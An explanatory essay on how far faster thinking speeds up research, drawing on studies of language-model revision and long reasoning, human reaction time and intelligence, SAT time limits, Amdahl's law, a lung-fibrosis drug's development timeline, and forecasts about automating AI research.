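Repeated revision may have an advantage over separate attempts because a later answer can build on an earlier one. In *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling*, Rance, Pizzati and colleagues (2026) found that later answers often fail to do this. They tested three revision methods with three models on olympiad mathematics and puzzles about games. In 54% of runs, the model settled within the first four rounds on a group of similar answers and rarely left it afterwards.

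Settling down is good if the answer is right, but some runs settled on wrong answers. In about 15% of cases where two runs on the same problem had both settled, one had only wrong answers and the other had at least one right answer. The run with only wrong answers could have found a right one, but more rounds were unlikely to help it.

Rance and colleagues then chose a model at random for each step, on the theory that one model may reject an answer that another keeps repeating. Early trapping fell by 21 percentage points. The share of problems for which a correct answer appeared at some stage was 3.3 percentage points higher in the mixed runs than in the same number of separate attempts. The mixed runs were also more likely to abandon a correct answer after finding it. Final accuracy rose by about two points in the tests where the runs gradually returned to using only the strongest model.

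These experiments didn't include the most capable models, which may get stuck less. They suggest that a model needs different ideas as well as more time. This fits the simulations in which slow learners kept an organisation's beliefs varied.

#### Longer reasoning

A single chain of reasoning can also go on too long. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes tasks designed to make models less accurate the longer they reason. In one kind, a model is told that someone has an apple and an orange, along with some irrelevant probabilities, and has to say how many fruits she has. The longer the model reasons, the more likely it is to use the probabilities. On standard arithmetic tests, accuracy stayed high however long the models reasoned, so the effect depends on the task containing something misleading.

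Some researchers have forced models to keep reasoning after they would have stopped, for example by adding the word "Wait". *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) found that accuracy was higher and more stable when the model could look back at only some of its earlier thoughts. Old mistakes may have been misleading the model, or it may just stay on track more easily with less to reread.

### People

Psychologists have compared mental speed with intelligence scores for over a century. In a typical test, someone rests a finger on a button and moves it as soon as one of several lights comes on. In 2008, Leah Sheppard and Philip Vernon reviewed 172 studies with more than 50,000 participants. The average correlation between intelligence scores and the time people took on tests of mental speed was −0.24, so people with higher scores tended to be faster.

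This relationship is weak. Someone whose speed is one standard deviation above average would have an expected IQ only 3.6 points above average. If we picked two people at random, the faster one would have the higher IQ about 58% of the time, assuming both measures follow bell curves.

The link can be stronger when the sample is more varied and the task requires a choice. In a 2001 paper on 900 Scots tested in their fifties, Ian Deary and colleagues reported a correlation of −0.31 when there was one possible signal and −0.49 when there were four. At −0.49, the faster of two people would have the higher score about 66% of the time.

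#### Slower on hard problems

In 2023, Michael Schirner, Gustavo Deco and Petra Ritter found in data from 650 people that those with higher intelligence scores were quicker on easy problems but took longer on hard ones. They also simulated the participants' brains. When activity in different regions was more synchronised, the simulated decision circuits took longer but combined more of the evidence before choosing, rather than deciding prematurely.

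At least part of the pattern may have a simpler explanation. Someone who can't see how to solve a hard puzzle may guess and move on, while someone who is making progress has a reason to continue. The extra time would then be a sign of ability rather than its cause. Either way, the time someone takes over a problem doesn't measure how fast her brain works, because a person with a fast brain can take longer than a person with a slow one if she does much more thinking before she stops.

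#### What a correlation can show

A correlation across different people doesn't show what would happen if one person became faster. Good health or better attention might improve both reaction times and reasoning. More intelligent people might also be faster because they find better ways to do the speed test. Even if faster brains do cause higher scores, few adults react three times as fast as others, so these studies provide almost no evidence about a mind that runs a thousand times as fast.

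An experiment with time limits tests the question more directly, because giving someone 50% more time is a bit like making her think 50% faster. In 2004 Brent Bridgeman, Catherine Trapani and Edward Curley removed questions from some sections of the SAT, an American college admissions test, but left the time limit unchanged, so students had about one and a half times as long for each question. On a scale from 200 to 800, verbal scores rose by less than 10 points and mathematics scores by less than 30.

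Students with high scores tended to gain more from extra time, and those with scores of 400 or lower gained nothing. Similarly, the better chess program gained more from extra time. The test is limited evidence because most students nearly finish it in the usual time. Fifty per cent more time could help much more on a problem that takes months.

### Laboratories

In most research, thinking is only part of the work. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that speeding up one part of a computation leaves the time for the rest unchanged. If a fraction *f* of a project is thinking, and thinking becomes *s* times as fast, then the whole project becomes

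1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

times as fast. Suppose a ten-year project consists of eight years of thinking and two years of experiments. If thinking becomes 1,000 times as fast, the eight years shrink to three days, but the experiments still take two years. The project is therefore about five times as fast.

| Share of the project that is thinking | Thinking 10 times as fast | Thinking 1,000 times as fast | Thinking takes no time |
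|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times as fast | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

After the first tenfold increase, an 80% project has little left to gain from faster thinking. The best way to speed it up further is to shorten the experiments.

#### A drug for scarred lungs

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and makes breathing steadily harder. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein the drug acts on and to design the molecule. The company says this took about 18 months, ending in early 2021. It then tested the drug in animals, in healthy volunteers, and in 71 patients for 12 weeks. On 9 September 2026 it announced that it had dosed the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large final test before a company applies for approval. The lead investigator expects approval to take another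 three to four years if things go well.

On that schedule the project will have taken between 10 and 11 years, including a year and a half to find the drug. If the AI had found it instantly, the whole project would have been only about 1.2 times as fast. Most of the remaining time is spent waiting for information that thinking can't supply. Lungs scar over months and years, so doctors can't find out in a week whether a drug slows the scarring.

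Amdahl's law assumes that the amount of experimental work stays the same. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. If better thinking raised the success rate from one in ten to two in ten, a company would need half as many trials for each successful drug, even if no trial went faster. Careful planning might also let researchers run some tests at the same time. So the law limits how much today's way of working can be sped up, but researchers may be able to change it.

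#### Why mathematics and software moved first

The time it takes to check an idea varies enormously between fields. If a programmer spends an hour on a change and the tests take a minute, removing the hour makes the cycle 61 times as fast. If a biologist spends a month designing a trial that takes a year, removing the month makes the cycle 1.08 times as fast. A one-second test can return 31 million error signals in the year the trial takes to return its first result.

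Fast checks also make reinforcement learning cheaper. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028, so learning from graded attempts is becoming more important. In biology, feedback is often slower, noisier and more expensive.

Machine-checked proofs and software tests thus gave mathematics and programming the two things AI needed, practice that used few resources and quick results. In *Grant Sanderson*, an interview from mid-2026, Patel said that AI was progressing faster in mathematics than in any other field. He reminded Sanderson, who makes popular videos about mathematics, of a question from three years earlier about whether an AI that could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad would be able to do anything a person can. Sanderson had correctly predicted that winning gold would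 be just one more benchmark.

Even in mathematics, only some kinds of checking are fast. A computer can verify a proof in minutes, but mathematicians may need a century to find out whether a new concept was worth having. Some checking is just as slow in science, as Patel illustrates with Copernicus in *Terence Tao*, an interview with the mathematician. Copernicus put the planets in circular orbits around the Sun, and his model was less accurate than Ptolemy's, which had the Sun going round the Earth. An automatic check on the accuracy of predictions would have rejected Copernicus's model, and Kepler didn't replace the circles with ellipses until more than sixty years later.

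#### Will AI research be next?

In November 2026 Dwarkesh Patel argued that what had happened in mathematics was about to happen in AI research. According to Buntz's *As AI bubble talk grows, Dwarkesh Patel predicts recursive self-improvement*, he thought AIs as good as the best human AI researchers were "only a couple of years away, and possibly only a couple of months away". The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap* quotes his prediction that AI will match the best human experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year Patel had expected superintelligence to take most of a decade or longer, and the speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason he changed his mind.

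Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, expects a longer wait. In a debate that Patel published later that month, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median estimate for full automation was 2040. The two men's forecasts are partly compatible, because 20% is a substantial chance and they were not predicting exactly the same thing. But Patel's central expectation is roughly a decade earlier than Erdil's.

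AI research falls between mathematics and medicine in how quickly ideas can be tested. Researchers can test a change to a program in minutes and a small model in hours. Chan and colleagues tentatively extrapolate that by mid-2028 AI will be able to carry out research projects that last months, which is closer to Patel's view. But they also report that training a leading model can take three months or more. If AI progress became ten times as fast, a year's worth would take about five weeks, less than half the length of one such training run.

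Developers could get round this by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training, or by finding ways to train models with less computation. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go. AI's success in mathematics is good evidence that it will soon do the parts of the job that a computer can check quickly. It is much weaker evidence about work that depends on long training runs, because checking a line of a proof doesn't require a three-month wait.

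Patel's prediction about every field is also about ability, which an AI can have long before it gets results. For example, an AI could become the world's best drug designer by 2030 and still have to wait years to learn whether its first drug works.
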